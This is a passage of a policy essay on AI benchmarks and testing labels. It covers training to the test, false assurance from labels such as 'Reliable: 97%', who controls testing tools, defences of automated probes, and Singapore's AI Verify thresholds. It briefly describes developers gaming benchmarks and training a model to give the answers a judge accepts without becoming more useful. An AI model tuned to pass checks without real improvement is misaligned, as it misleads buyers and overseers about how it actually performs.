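In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) worry about training to the test. They cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the company's team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve Llama 4's results. They also criticise OpenAI for funding FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, under an arrangement that the parties kept secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The Llama 4 case is good evidence that a developer will bend the rules when a score is valuable. The FrontierMath case shows only that OpenAI had an opportunity to cheat.

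Promptfoo's fresh prompts make the test harder to memorise, but its list of faults and grading criteria are public. A developer could therefore train a model to give the cautious answers the judge accepts without making it more useful or careful elsewhere.

The second worry is false assurance. A commentator for Corporate Compliance Insights writes from experience that organisations can become very good at showing they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Eriksson and colleagues collected about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks and warn against trusting them too much. They looked specifically for criticism, so the collection shows the range of faults researchers have found but not how common each fault is.

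A simple experiment could provide better evidence on false assurance. A researcher could show half of a group of buyers "Reliable: 97%" and the other half "34 of 35 prompts passed", which describe the same result, then ask everyone how often they expect the system to fail at its job. If the buyers who saw "Reliable: 97%" expected far fewer failures, the label would be misleading them.

Critics also object that a few organisations decide what counts as good behaviour. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that scores text with a single service, Perspective API. Researchers came to treat its definition of toxicity as the standard despite its known biases, and its owner is about to close the service. OpenAI's plan to buy the company behind Promptfoo raises a similar concern, because it would give a maker of AI models control of a tool that customers use to test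 such models. Anyone can inspect and change the open-source probes, but many users will probably keep the defaults.

Defenders of automated tests reply that cheap, repeatable tests find real faults. According to Princeton University's comment, the judge model in the Rabanser study found one rule violation more often than any other, charging or refunding the wrong amount, and the final accuracy scores would not have revealed it. Having people read that many records after every software update would cost too much.

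They can also point out that a failure is informative even when a pass is not. Suppose 30% of assistants have a fault that lets an attacker read other people's records. A set of probes triggers the fault in 40% of the assistants that have it, and 1% of sound assistants still fail by mistake after a person has checked the failures. Failing the test then raises the chance that an assistant has the fault from 30% to about 94%, and passing lowers it only to about 21%. On these figures the probes are well worth running, but passing them would do little to justify a label.

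Their last argument is that waiting for full validation would leave buyers with nothing. AI Verify Foundation calls the science of AI testing "nascent", and even Branford and Kraft accept that people keep using benchmarks partly for lack of a better alternative. The argument is persuasive for a general-purpose model, which has too many uses for anyone to validate a word like "reliable" across all of them, but less so for a system with one job. If a caseworker takes five minutes to check an answer, the two samples of 1,000 answers for the benefits assistant would take about 167 hours. That is a little over four weeks of one person's time, which an office about to send thousands of claimants to the assistant can probably spare.

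Most of the critics' evidence counts against the labels and the competition for high scores, while the defenders' evidence supports running the tests, so both can be right. A publisher could keep every test and replace the heading "Reliable" with "Tests relevant to reliability", and a manager could still find the results that bear on a policy. The new heading would have less marketing appeal, and a buyer might wonder which relevant tests were missing.

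### Who sets the pass mark

The makers of AI Verify tried not to decide what counts as ethical. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023) states that it does not define ethical standards, "i.e. no pass or fail". The government's launch announcement, MDDI's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, says that the toolkit checks developers' claims about their own systems, and that the tests don't guarantee that a system is completely safe or free of bias.

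This partly answers the objection about power, because no central body decides how fair is fair enough. But the company testing its own system decides instead, and it can choose a standard it already meets. It can also tell customers that it "used AI Verify", which many may take to mean that it passed.

Singapore's newer tools for generative AI come closer to an overall judgement. In AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, a test for leaks of confidential data ends with a rating from A to E. The tool follows IMDA's voluntary guidelines, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which cover how to judge whether a system has met a threshold. A grade is easier to use than a table of results, but someone had to choose the boundary between an A and a B, and a hospital might want a stricter boundary than a shop.

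A threshold is easier to challenge when the supplier states it as part of the claim. NTIA's *Purpose of evaluation*, from a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, distinguishes between checking a supplier's claims and judging a system by independent criteria. Checking claims is better suited to yes-or-no findings, and US consumer protection law often provides remedies when a commercial claim is false. A claim that an assistant is "reliable" would be hard to disprove. If the supplier instead promises that at most 2% of answers will mislead claimants about money or deadlines, and the true figure is 5%, an adviser could probably disprove the claim by checking 300 conversations.
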